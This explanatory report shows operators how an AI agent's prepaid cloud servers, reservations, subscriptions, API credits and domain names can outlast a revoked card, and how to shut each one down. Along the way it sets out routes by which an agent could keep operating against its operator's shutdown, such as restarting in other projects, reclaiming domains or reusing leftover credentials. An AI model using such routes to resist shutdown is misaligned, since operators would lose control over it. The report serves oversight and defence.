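An operator can close the account instead of waiting for a bill to go unpaid. AWS usually confirms the closure by email within minutes, but the closure can take several hours to reach every region and service. The agent then loses access to everything in the account. Requests from other AWS accounts for data or services that the account shared with them should also fail.

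To close a standalone account, the operator must sign in as the *root user*, the login tied to the email address used to open the account. A program can't close the account through the API. If the agent opened the account with its own email address, the operator will probably need control of that mailbox first. A company can close member accounts from its management account, but AWS limits how many it can close in any 30-day period.

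AWS keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days. During that time the company can reopen the account through AWS support if it pays what it owes within the first 30 days, but reopening it restarts the charges for everything left in it. The operator should delete the agent's machines before closing the account, so that they don't return if a colleague reopens it to look for a file.

Subscriptions to other companies' software, bought through the AWS Marketplace, don't end automatically when the account closes, so the operator has to cancel them separately. CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs account activity, can also keep delivering records after closure unless the operator deletes its log settings. Those settings don't help the agent, and an operator who wants a record of the shutdown has a reason to keep them. Any domain names in the account follow a separate timetable.

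### Bills that outlast the machine

Customers can't cancel AWS Reserved Instances or Savings Plans by closing their account, and AWS charges them for the full term even if they end their contract. A customer who paid for a reservation entirely upfront owes nothing more but loses the unused portion. Customers who chose partial or no upfront payment continue to receive invoices.

Suppose the agent had chosen the no-upfront option, at $50 a month, and the operator closed the account on 1 June 2026. The agent would lose access that day, but the company would owe another 33 payments, or $1,650, by the end of February 2029. After the first 90 days, nobody could sign in to see or pay the bills, so the operator should save a list of the reservations beforehand and agree with AWS on how to pay.

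AWS says that bills for reservations continue until the term ends, which some customers may not expect. The University of Iowa tells staff who close an AWS account that they will lose the rest of any reservation and that charges will stop, though it may be describing its own internal billing. AWS lists reservations for databases and other services as well as for machines. In May 2026 it made clear that two more kinds of reserved capacity can't be cancelled and remain payable for the full term, according to ConductAtlas.

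AWS refunds part of an upfront fee if it ends the customer's contract without cause or stops offering that kind of reservation. It doesn't owe this refund if it ends the contract over an unpaid bill. Customers can also get part of the fee back on some Windows and Red Hat machines if AWS passes on an increase in the software licence price, but an operator can't count on that happening.

Selling the reservation is more promising. AWS runs a marketplace where customers can sell standard Reserved Instances that have more than a month left. If the agent paid the upfront fee by credit card, the company can't sell until 30 days after the payment. It also needs an American bank account and an AWS account in good standing, so it should sell before any bill is overdue. Customers can't sell Savings Plans or the convertible type of Reserved Instance, which they can exchange for a different configuration.

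If the company uses AWS for other work, it may do better to keep the account and use the agent's prepaid reservation for its own matching machines. As with a spare software licence, this is safe only after the operator has removed every login and key that the agent could use.

### Azure reservations

Azure also sells discounted one- and three-year reservations, but it lets customers return most of them. Microsoft refunds the unused days at the purchase price or the current price, whichever is lower. If an agent paid $3,600 for a three-year reservation on 1 March 2026 and the operator returned it on 1 June, Microsoft would refund about $3,300, assuming the price hadn't changed. AWS would refund nothing in the same situation.

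Microsoft limits these refunds to $50,000 of cancelled commitments in any 12 months. The limit covers everything under one billing profile, so the company may already have used some of it on unrelated reservations. Payments that aren't yet due also count toward it. In Microsoft's example, a customer pays $3,000 a month for three years, a total of $108,000. The customer can't cancel until it has paid $58,000, which would take 20 months.

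Microsoft doesn't currently charge for early cancellation, although it may introduce a 12% fee. Some products, including Red Hat and SUSE software plans, aren't refundable. Customers can exchange many reservations without using up the $50,000 limit. However, an exchange starts a new term that must cost at least as much as the remaining commitment, so it doesn't help a company that wants to stop paying.

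A refund may be hard to get after revocation. Microsoft sends the money to the credit card used for the purchase and tells customers who have changed cards to contact support. Only an owner or administrator of the reservation can request a refund. If the agent made the purchase, the operator may first have to get one of those roles.

Some large customers buy reservations with money prepaid to Microsoft under an enterprise contract. Microsoft returns any refund to that prepaid balance, where it could pay for other Azure services, so the operator should remove the agent's access before requesting a refund. Returning a reservation only ends the discount, and the agent's machines keep running at the normal price until someone shuts them down.

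### Google Cloud commitments

Google calls its version *committed use discounts*. With a resource-based commitment, the customer gets lower prices by promising to pay for a minimum amount of processors, memory or other hardware for one or three years. With a flexible commitment, the discount applies to eligible spending across every project billed to the same account. Google Cloud's *Committed use discounts (CUDs) for Compute Engine* says that customers can't cancel a commitment.

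Google does let customers stop the machines quickly, by disabling billing for the project. This has a much stronger effect on machines than on API access, where an agent can be left with free use of some Gemini models, as the section on API credits explained. Google Cloud's *Billing questions* says that disabling billing deactivates all of the project's resources. Terra's *How to disable workspace billing*, written for users of a biomedical research platform on Google Cloud, says that the change takes effect immediately and that users can no longer open their stored data or run analysis tools.

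An operator can therefore stop every machine in a project with one setting, without waiting for a payment to fail, but this could destroy evidence. In *how to minimize accidental cloud cost on google cloud platform*, van Holsteijn reports Google's warning that some resources may be impossible to recover and recommends the method only for projects whose loss the customer can accept. If the agent isn't doing urgent harm, the operator should copy its files and logs first.

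Disabling billing for one project doesn't cancel a commitment. Google Cloud attaches spending commitments to the billing account, so they also lower the price of machines in any other project the account pays for. An agent that can create projects or connect them to the billing account could restart in another project at the reduced price. The operator should remove both permissions before disabling billing.

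The company can still use a resource-based commitment the agent bought. Google Cloud lets customers move a project to a different billing account without interrupting its machines, and the discount moves with the project. If the agent's project was paid for through a contractor's billing account, the company could move both the project and its discount to an account it controls. Because the machines keep running during the move, the operator should shut down the agent's programs and delete its keys beforehand.

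## Multi-year domain registrations

Buying a domain name creates an entry in a registry's database, which browsers and mail servers use to find the machines behind the name. Registrars sell names for fixed terms, typically one to ten years according to *FAQs for Registrants* from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN is a non-profit that accredits registrars and sets rules for generic endings such as .com and .org. Agents can buy names through Stripe Projects, so a single payment in 2026 could hold a name until 2036.

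### Why the name survives revocation

ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) requires a registrar to send the registry certain data about each domain, including its name, its expiry date, the registrar's identity and the domain's *name servers* (the machines that give out its address). The required data don't include the customer's payment card, so the registry has no reason to change the entry when that card stops working. The registrar has no reason to charge the card again until the domain comes up for renewal.

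A registrar must have reasonable assurance of payment before it activates a domain name. A credit card charge is enough, provided the customer can't cancel the obligation to pay once the name is active.

Suppose an agent registers a domain name for five years on 1 March 2026, and the operator revokes the card on 1 June. The registration still has 1,734 days left, compared with 273 for an annual software plan bought on the same day. A ten-year registration would have 3,561 days left.

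Automatic renewal can extend the registration if the registrar has a backup card or prepaid balance to charge, so the operator should turn it off before the last day of the term. DNSimple, which sells and manages domain names, renews some names before they expire, according to its *Domain Expiration Reference*.

An operator who can't log in to the domain's account can still find its registrar and expiry date, because ICANN requires registrars to publish both in a free lookup service. The lookup often omits the domain holder's details, which registrars began redacting in 2018 because of European privacy law, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026). The industry still hasn't settled who should be able to see them.

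### What happens when the term ends

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to remind the *registrant*, the person or organisation it has recorded as the holder of the name, about a month and about a week before a generic name expires. The registrar must send another reminder within five days after expiry, unless the registrant has renewed the name or the registrar has deleted it. An operator who has taken over the agent's mailbox may discover a forgotten domain from these reminders, but the first one for a ten-year registration could be almost ten years away.

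The registrar can delete the name any time after it expires. Many registrars first allow a renewal period, which can last from 1 to 45 days according to ICANN's *Renewing Your Domain Name*. Before deleting the name, the registrar must, as far as the registry allows, interrupt *name resolution*, which turns a domain name into a machine's address. If it deletes the name within eight days of expiry, the interruption must start at expiry. If it waits longer, it has to interrupt resolution only for the last eight days in which the registrant can renew. In ICANN's example, a name expires on 1 October and the registrar deletes it on 20 October, so the name could keep working until 12 October.

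Deletion normally starts a 30-day redemption period. The registry stops the name from resolving and blocks transfers to other registrars, but the registrant can still ask the registrar to restore it, usually for a fee. If the name is not restored, the registry holds it for another five days, during which nobody can recover it. After that, anyone can register it.

For the five-year name in the example, the fastest and slowest versions of this process look like this:

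| Event | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| The paid term ends | 1 March 2031 | 1 March 2031 |
| The name stops working | 1 March 2031 | 7 April 2031 |
| The registrar deletes the name | 1 March 2031 | 15 April 2031 |
| The redemption period ends | 31 March 2031 | 15 May 2031 |
| Anyone can register the name | 5 April 2031 | 20 May 2031 |

In the slowest case, the domain name can work for 1,771 days after the operator revokes the card, and its entry stays in the registry for 1,814 days. During the last 43 days, the entry is useful only to a registrant who wants the name back.

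Some registrars depart from this timetable. A registrar can auction an expired name or keep it instead of deleting it. At DNSimple, a name stops working as soon as it expires, and the 29 days that the company's partners may allow for renewal aren't guaranteed.

ICANN's expiry policy doesn't cover country-code domains. These include superseal.cc from the first section, because .cc belongs to the Cocos (Keeling) Islands. DNSimple warns that domains outside ICANN's rules may have different recovery periods or none, and that some registries delete them immediately. The dates in the table are therefore reliable only for generic domains.

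### Disputed payments

Disputing the card charge may not end a registration. ICANN requires the obligation to pay to be final, so the registrant may still owe the fee after the cardholder gets the money back. The registrar's contract with its customer determines whether the registrar suspends the name, deletes it or only demands payment. An operator should read that contract and check with the registrar before disputing the charge.

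If the registrar ends the contract, it must normally delete the name within 45 days. ICANN makes exceptions for "extenuating circumstances", including a customer's dispute over the amount of a bill, and in those circumstances the registrar may also renew the name without the registrant's consent. An operator who disputes a renewal price could therefore give the registrar grounds to keep the name registered.

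ICANN says a registrar can't refuse to transfer a name to another registrar merely because the name has expired, but it can refuse if the customer hasn't paid for an earlier registration period. An unpaid fee may therefore stop an agent from taking the name elsewhere, though it would also hinder an operator who wants to move it to the company's own registrar.

### Failure to verify contact details

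ICANN's *2023 Global Amendment to Registrar Accreditation Agreements*, which took effect on 7 August 2023, requires the registrar to check the registrant's email address or telephone number within 15 days of registration. If the registrant doesn't respond, the registrar must either verify the details manually or suspend the name. If somebody else pays for the name and doesn't respond, the registrar must check that person's details manually but doesn't have to suspend the name, so an operator who pays the bill can't get the name suspended by ignoring the registrar's emails.

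The email verification check stops few names. Namecheap's *The ICANN86 verification debate* (2026) analysed 5,350,455 generic domain names that customers registered with or transferred to the registrar Spaceship over twelve months. Spaceship suspended 10,219 of them, about 0.2%, because the registrant hadn't verified an email address in time. ICANN allows registrars to skip the check if the customer has already verified the address, and Spaceship does so.

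If an email to the registrant bounces later in the term, or the registrar has another reason to think the registrant's details are wrong, the registrar must verify them again within 15 days or suspend the name. Anyone can report inaccurate details, and the registrar must then take reasonable steps to investigate. An operator without access to the account can therefore file a report if the agent registered the name with false details.

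Deleting the agent's mailbox could also eventually get the domain suspended. But a registrar may not email the registrant for months, and the operator would lose the mailbox needed to recover the account.

### Abuse reports

Since 5 April 2024, registrars have had to act promptly to stop or disrupt "DNS abuse" (ICANN, 2024). Com Laude's *Global Amendment to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement (RAA)* defines this as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly sending visitors to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. The duty begins when the registrar receives "actionable evidence".

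ICANN's abuse rule clearly covers an agent that uses its domain name for phishing, but not one that spent too much money or runs a website its operator no longer wants. In those cases, the operator can still ask the registrar for help, though the rule doesn't require the registrar to provide it.

Namecheap found that the median time from registration to suspension for abuse was 69 days. About a quarter of the suspended names were no more than 15 days old, and 98% had passed the email check. The data cover only one year, so they omit later suspensions, and the true median may be longer. The median also doesn't show how quickly Spaceship responds to a report, because the abuse may have started weeks after registration. Another reason for caution is that Namecheap sells domain names and was arguing against stricter checks.

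Two proposals could make abusive names easier to stop. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC, 2026) has recommended that registrars verify a registrant's details before a new name can work. An ICANN working group has proposed that registrars check other domains associated with an abusive one, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* (2026). These checks could find names that an operator had missed, but the working group still had to review public comments before finishing its recommendations.

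### Court orders and trademark disputes

A court can order a registrar to suspend or transfer a domain name. Registrars have a strong reason to obey, because ICANN can end the accreditation of one that disobeys a court order about the use of a name it manages. Registrants must also accept the jurisdiction of the courts where the registrar is located, so an operator who can't identify the registrant has at least one court to approach.

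If the domain name contains the company's trademark, the company may be able to use the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy, an out-of-court procedure that can lead to the name being cancelled or transferred. If the registration expires during the case, the company can renew it on the same terms as the registrant, and the registrar then puts the name on hold. Without this right to renew, a domain name registered to an agent could lapse and someone else could register it before the case ended.

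### Names in a closed cloud account

A domain registration can end long before its paid term does if the customer closes the account that holds it. AWS sells domains through its Route 53 service. After a customer closes an account, AWS sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain. Depending on the domain's registrar, AWS either deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it to that registrar.

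If the operator in the example closed the AWS account on 1 June 2026, the five-year name would stop working around 6 June and could be gone by early July. To keep the name, a company should move it out of the account before closing the account. If AWS releases the name to a registrar, the registration may continue, so the operator should ask that registrar who can now manage it.

### What a name needs in order to work

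When someone visits a website, their computer looks up the domain's name servers in the registry, gets the website's IP address from one of them, and connects to the machine at that address. For email, the name servers direct the sender to a mail service instead. If the name servers stop responding, the website and email addresses stop working even though the registration is paid up.

Name-server hosting is often included free with the registration or provided by a separate company, so it may continue after funding is cut, even if the server or mail service the domain points to has stopped.

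Most websites also need a *certificate*, a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. When a certificate expires, browsers show a warning that drives most visitors away. Email to addresses at the domain can still arrive, because the mail service uses its own certificate.

The companies that issue certificates and those that make browsers set the maximum lifetime together in a group called the CA/Browser Forum. In April 2025, they voted for CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum from 398 days to 47 in stages. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour, as did 25 of the 30 certificate companies, while the other five abstained. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the schedule:

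| Date the certificate is issued | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 onwards | 47 days |

The 200-day limit was still in effect in November 2026, when Hicks last updated the timeline in *47-Day TLS Certificates*. Each limit applies only to new certificates, so the agent could use a certificate issued on 1 March 2026, the day it bought the name, until 3 April 2027. One issued on 1 June 2026, the day of revocation, would expire by 18 December. The agent would need at least 23 certificates to cover the full five years, even if it used each one until its last day.

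A website needs a valid certificate to work properly, but it can keep renewing one after the card is revoked. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, issues certificates for free, and a program on the server can renew them automatically. The program proves that it controls the domain name by placing a file on the website or a record on the name servers, so renewal requires these systems to keep working but does not require the card. DigiCert, which sells certificates, says the 47-day limit makes automation essential, so websites with paid certificates are likely to use renewal programs too.

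### Taking the name away from the agent

An operator who controls the registrar account can usually disable the domain within minutes. The operator should first revoke the agent's logins and API keys, because an agent that keeps them can change the name servers back or start a transfer to another registrar. The operator should then lock the domain against transfers and either remove its name-server settings or ask the registrar to put it on hold. Some visitors may still reach the old server for a few hours, because networks store recent DNS answers. If the server is doing harm, the operator should shut it down as well.

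Keeping a prepaid domain name until its term ends is usually better than deleting it, and costs nothing until renewal. Once the registry releases a deleted name, a stranger can register it and receive email meant for its old addresses, including password resets for accounts the agent opened. Before letting the name expire, the operator should change the email address on every account that uses the domain.

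The agent may also hold a certificate that remains valid after the operator takes over the name. The certificate is of little use once the name points elsewhere, and the operator can ask the issuer to revoke it. The CA/Browser Forum considers revocation less reliable than expiry because browsers enforce expiry dates consistently but don't always learn of revocations. The issuer may also give the agent a new certificate by reusing an earlier check that the agent controlled the name. The Forum's ballot will cut the time issuers can reuse such checks from 398 days to 10 by March 2029.

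Taking control is harder if the company isn't the registrant. ICANN's *Деятельность и заседания Правления*, a page on its board's activities, describes a customer who said he had registered hitechbuy.com through a reseller and complained of receiving no renewal reminders. ICANN's compliance staff found that the documents he supplied named the reseller as the registrant throughout. An invoice may not be enough to recover a domain, so an operator whose agent used a reseller has reason to check which name is on the registration.

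### What a bare name leaves

A domain name still provides a stable address after an agent loses its server, mail service and API credits, though the name alone can't run a program, store a file or answer a message. Once the name points to a new server, old links and programs set up to contact it will work again. With a new mail service, whoever controls the name can also receive messages sent to the old addresses and reply from them.

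That identity may become more useful with age. Namecheap says criminals now seek out older domains because reputation-based filters are less likely to block them. A domain that has sat unused for four years could therefore help an agent more than a new one, but only if the agent still has access to the registrar account and has another computer to run on.

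## Which purchases leave an AI agent the most lasting capability

*Capability* here means what a purchase lets an agent do without further payment, such as reason with a model, run programs, store data, communicate, or have an address where others can find it. A domain name can outlast everything else an agent buys, but it does almost nothing on its own, so an operator has to compare purchases by capability as well as by how long they last.

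### The five purchases compared

The table assumes that the agent buys each service for the longest term on sale and that the operator revokes the card the same day, just after the payment settles. Some of these terms are longer than in the earlier examples. Hostinger sells virtual servers for up to 24 months and charges the full price upfront. OVHcloud has sold upfront commitments of the same length. It now calls them a legacy feature, but existing ones renew for another full period unless the customer cancels.

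| Purchase | Longest paid term | Effective persistence after revoking only the card | After a payment reversal | After closing the account | Capability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | Usually 1 year | 100 days for $500 spent at $5 a day, and usually no more than a year | OpenAI removes credits equal to the disputed amount | Access ends, and the customer usually loses the balance | Reasoning with a model |
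| Software subscription | 1 year, or 3 years at Microsoft | The prepaid term, plus 28 days at Slack; often one or two months if the vendor bills monthly | The vendor decides, and may treat the bill as unpaid | Access ends, and the vendor may delete the files | Communicating and storing data; sometimes running automations |
| Virtual server | 2 years | The prepaid term, plus 7 days at OVHcloud with automatic renewal | Hostwinds ends the service; other hosts may differ | The server stops | Running programs, storing data, communicating and having an internet address; slow reasoning with a small model |
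| Reservation | 3 years | 30 to 61 days in the AWS example | AWS may suspend the account for non-payment | The machines stop, but any instalments continue | None without a machine |
| Domain name | 10 years | 10 years, plus up to 37 days | The registrar decides, and the name may stay registered | AWS suspends the name after about 5 days; other registrars may differ | An address, if a server or mail service is attached |

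The table doesn't cover organisations that Anthropic bills monthly for requests they have already made. These organisations have no balance to run out, so their agents would presumably keep running until Anthropic acted on an unpaid invoice.

Google Workspace customers who are billed monthly can pay for a year in advance, according to *FAQs*, a guide on Google's developer forum. The money stays in the account as credit and covers each month's bill. An operator who sees monthly invoices and expects the service to fail within 60 days could be wrong by most of a year.

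A server that runs from a prepaid balance may stop much sooner than one with a fixed term. UpCloud, a hosting company, shuts down all of a customer's servers when the customer's credit runs out. It removes the servers after a month without credit and permanently deletes their storage after two months, so an operator has some time to recover files after the agent's programs stop. DigitalOcean keeps servers running when credit runs out and adds the cost to the next bill.

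### Ranking by duration

From longest to shortest, the order is domain name, software subscription, virtual server, API credits and reservation.

A domain name registered for ten years lasts seven years longer than the next longest-lasting purchase, but not every seller offers ten-year terms. Hostinger renews names for at most two or three years at a time. Aruba Cloud's *What happens when the credit runs out?* describes domains that last twelve months and renew from the customer's prepaid credit. If there isn't enough credit at the end of the year, Aruba Cloud suspends the name, and anyone can register it 30 to 70 days later. Revoking a card doesn't stop these renewals while credit remains.

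Subscriptions rank above servers only because Microsoft sells some of them for three years. A one-year subscription and a one-year server last equally long, apart from the grace period at the end. Servers could move into second place if the agent pays twice. Hostinger lets customers renew early and adds the new term to the existing expiry date, up to one term ahead, so a 24-month server could run for almost four years. Hostinger also sells ordinary web hosting for 48 months in a single payment, but it gives customers less control than a virtual server.

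The order of the last two depends on how fast the agent spends its credits. In the AWS example, the machine ran for 30 to 61 days after revocation. An agent uses up $500 of credits within 61 days if it spends more than $8.20 a day, and within 30 days if it spends more than $16.67. A busy agent could therefore run out of credits before AWS suspends the machine.

### Why a three-year reservation comes last

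A reservation nominally ties for second place with a three-year Microsoft subscription. An agent could try to extend it by scheduling a second reservation to begin when the first ends, since AWS lets customers schedule a purchase up to three years ahead, according to *How billing works with Reserved Instances*. But AWS applies the discount only after any upfront payment succeeds, so the second reservation would be useless if no payment method worked on the day it was due to begin.

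A reservation for one machine covers up to one hour of machine time in each hour of the day. The agent can use this hour on one machine, or on four matching machines that run for 15 minutes each. It can't save unused time for later, and it pays the normal price for any time above the limit.

A prepaid reservation for an AWS machine usually stops working before its term ends because AWS can suspend the whole account over an unpaid bill for the machine's disk, internet address and traffic, even if that bill is only a few dollars.

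If a company's management account pays that bill, the reserved machine could run for the full three years, longer than a two-year server and much longer than $500 of credits would last.

AWS shares a reservation's discount among accounts on the same consolidated bill. If a company closes the account that bought the reservation, its other accounts can keep using the discount until AWS permanently deletes the closed account after 90 days. An agent with a login to one of the other accounts could start a matching machine there at the lower price.

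### Ranking by capability

A virtual server gives an agent the most capability, followed by a software subscription, API credits, a domain name and a reservation.

A server can run programs, store files, exchange messages with other systems and receive visitors at its own internet address. It can also run a small open-weight model, although slowly. Of the five purchases, only the server covers every part of the definition.

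A subscription usually provides communication and storage, and some products, such as GitHub, may also run scheduled programs. API credits provide only reasoning, so the agent's own program has to run somewhere else, such as on a server or an employee's laptop.

The domain name ranks low because it provides only an address, and registering it for nine extra years doesn't let the agent do anything more with it. A reservation ranks last because it is useless without a machine.

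This ranking counts the kinds of activity each purchase supports, but some activities matter more than others. An operator who is mainly worried about an agent making new decisions should rank API credits first. Scripts on a server can do a lot, but working out why the operator has started deleting accounts, or what to try next, requires a model.

### A domain, a server and $500 of credits

Suppose an agent buys a ten-year domain registration, twelve months of server rental and $500 of API credits on 1 June 2026. The operator revokes the agent's payment card later that day. The agent runs on the server, points the domain name at it and uses $5 of the credits a day on model requests.

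For the first 100 days, the agent can do everything it did before except make purchases. It can answer emails, change its website and write new programs. When the credits run out on 9 September 2026, work that depends on the paid model stops.

The server keeps running for another 265 days, until 1 June 2027. Programs the agent has already written can still publish pages, collect information and send scheduled messages. If one of them breaks, the agent can't repair it without a model.

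After the server stops, only the domain name remains, registered until 1 June 2036. No server responds at the address for about 90% of the ten-year registration, and model-driven work takes up less than 3% of it.

A different spending rate changes how long the agent can reason, but it has no effect on the server or the domain name:

| Spending per day | When model-driven work ends | How long scripts run afterwards |
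|---|---|---|
| $1 | Day 365, with $135 unspent | 0 days |
| $2 | Day 250 | 115 days |
| $5 | Day 100 | 265 days |
| $20 | Day 25 | 340 days |
| $50 | Day 10 | 355 days |

If the agent spends less than about $1.37 a day, the credits expire on the day the server stops. Scripts then never run alone, so the operator can't assume that the agent will lose its reasoning first. With a 24-month server, scripts would run for another year after the credits expired, even at $1 a day.

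The faster an agent spends its prepaid credits, the less work an operator can prevent by revoking its API keys, although the credits pay for the same total work. Suppose the agent has $500 in credits and the operator needs two weeks to get the keys revoked. If the agent spends $5 a day, revoking the keys still prevents 86 days of model-driven work. At $50 a day, the credits run out after 10 days, before the keys are revoked.

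The 100-day limit also depends on the agent having no other model. If the server holds a small open-weight model, the agent could keep reasoning, slowly and less reliably, until the server stops. The website ends after twelve months in either case.

### What an agent can use without its model

One objection to these rankings is that none of the other purchases matter once the operator cuts the agent's model access, because the agent can no longer use them.

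Cutting an agent's access to its model makes a domain name or a subscription without automations much less useful, even though the purchase lasts just as long. For example, a mailbox can keep collecting messages for a year, but the agent gains nothing if it can't read them.

A server or scheduled programs on GitHub can keep working without a model, so an operator who only revokes the API keys could leave the most harmful part of the agent's work running.

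The objection also assumes that nobody else has the agent's credentials. Another agent or a person who has them could use the server, mailbox and domain name immediately. The original agent could also resume if someone gave it access to another model. The operator should still cut off model access early, because this stops the agent from adapting, but should also deal with the server separately.

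### If the operator closes every account

For an operator who knows about and controls every account, the differences in duration mostly don't matter, because closing the accounts ends all five purchases within hours or days.

Closing an account can take several steps, however. OVHcloud's French terms, *CONDITIONS GENERALES DE SERVICE*, allow a customer to close an account only after ending and paying for every service in it, including each server. The customer must request the closure through a support ticket. Customers who want to end a commitment early must also contact support and pay whatever they still owe.

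The objection also doesn't apply to accounts the operator has missed. A forgotten $500 balance is usually gone within a year, while a forgotten ten-year domain registration lasts all ten years and is easier to overlook because it produces no monthly invoice. Duration therefore matters most because it determines how long a service can keep running after the operator fails to shut it down.

### Terms that providers can change

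Providers can also end or change a service before the paid term is over. AWS can end its agreement with a customer for any reason on 30 days' notice, even if the customer has bought a three-year reservation. It normally has to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important feature that a customer uses, but it can change the agreement by posting a new version online.

Providers sometimes change these deadlines, so one that an operator wrote down in January may have been wrong by summer. DigitalOcean removed its published 14-day limit this year. Giacom's *Microsoft introduction of Extended Service Terms (EST)* says that Microsoft's removal of the old grace period, from 4 May 2026, affects monthly, annual and three-year subscriptions.

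This discretion mostly lets providers end a service early, so the end of the paid term is still a sensible latest date to plan for. That date is a poor guide when the provider sets no shutdown deadline after a failed payment. DigitalOcean and AWS could both leave a machine running for days or weeks after a bill goes unpaid, and an operator can't calculate the shutdown date in advance.

A ten-year domain name would stay in first place, ahead of a three-year subscription, unless the registrar ended it more than seven years early. That could happen after an abuse report or a court order, but a change of a few weeks wouldn't affect the ranking. A few weeks could easily reverse the order of API credits and reservations in the last two places, so that order isn't a reliable guide for an operator.

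### Whether this has happened

One news search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an agent that kept running on prepaid services after its operator cut its funds. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies have little reason to publicise such a failure. Agents have also been able to buy services through Stripe Projects only since 30 April 2026, so an annual plan bought that day would still be running.

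A closely related report, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), describes emails that the news site Futurism received from agents on a platform called iLands. More than a dozen arrived in six weeks, and many offered to write articles for money. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. It claimed to "run on an internal token budget that drains with every action".

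Yun still had enough of that budget to send emails, so this case doesn't show an agent working after its funding was cut. If the claim is true, Yun depends on model access much as an agent with prepaid API credits does. But the claim comes from an email asking for money, so it may be exaggerated or invented.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that used AWS machines while trying to scan a network run by hobbyists. As the title suggests, the main problem was the cost. AWS normally bills for machines after they are used, so revoking the card wouldn't have cancelled charges already incurred. An operator who looks only at prepaid purchases could miss this more immediate risk.

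### What to limit beforehand

Because spending limits restrict only the price of a purchase, an operator should also limit how long each one can last.

Servers are the most important purchase to restrict because they can be prepaid for a long term and have the widest range of uses. Paying monthly costs more than paying for two years, but a server the operator overlooks will then stop within weeks. A host that shuts servers down when the balance reaches zero is safer still, provided the balance is small and the agent can't add money.

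For API credits, the operator can set the balance according to how long the agent may acceptably keep running after its card is revoked. If an agent spends $5 a day and the operator wants it to stop within about a week of revocation, the balance should be about $35. Automatic reload should be off, since it could refill the balance just before the operator revokes the card.

Subscriptions should be monthly where possible. If the company needs an annual plan, it should turn off automatic renewal on the day of purchase. According to Google's *Renew your Annual/Fixed-Term Plan contract*, an annual Workspace plan renews for another year by default, but Google suspends the service at the end of the term if the customer has chosen not to renew.

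A company can let an agent register domain names for up to one year and require a person's approval for anything longer. The company loses little this way, because it can renew a useful name every year. The agent shouldn't have permission to buy reservations, since they add a long commitment but little capability.

The company should also open every account in its own name, with an email address whose inbox the agent can't read. Otherwise the company may hold the payment card but be unable to close the account when it needs to.

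### Which accounts to deal with first

After revoking the card, the operator should normally start with the account that provides the agent's model. Revoking that account's API keys stops the agent from using the model to respond to the rest of the shutdown. If a server is already attacking someone, the operator should deal with the server first, because its programs may not need the model.

The hosting account comes next, along with any cloud account where the agent can start machines. Paying an overdue AWS bill can restart the agent's machines, so accounts with unpaid bills need particular care. The risk is lower at DigitalOcean, where someone has to turn the servers back on by hand after payment.

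The operator should take over the agent's mailbox and hosting account at the same time, and keep the mailbox open for account recovery. The operator can take over the other software accounts once the agent has lost its administrator rights and tokens.

The domain name is usually the least urgent, unless visitors are reaching something harmful through it. Once the operator has secured the registrar account, the company can leave the name registered. It should record the expiry date and make a specific team responsible for the domain, since the employee who handled the shutdown may have left before a ten-year registration ends.
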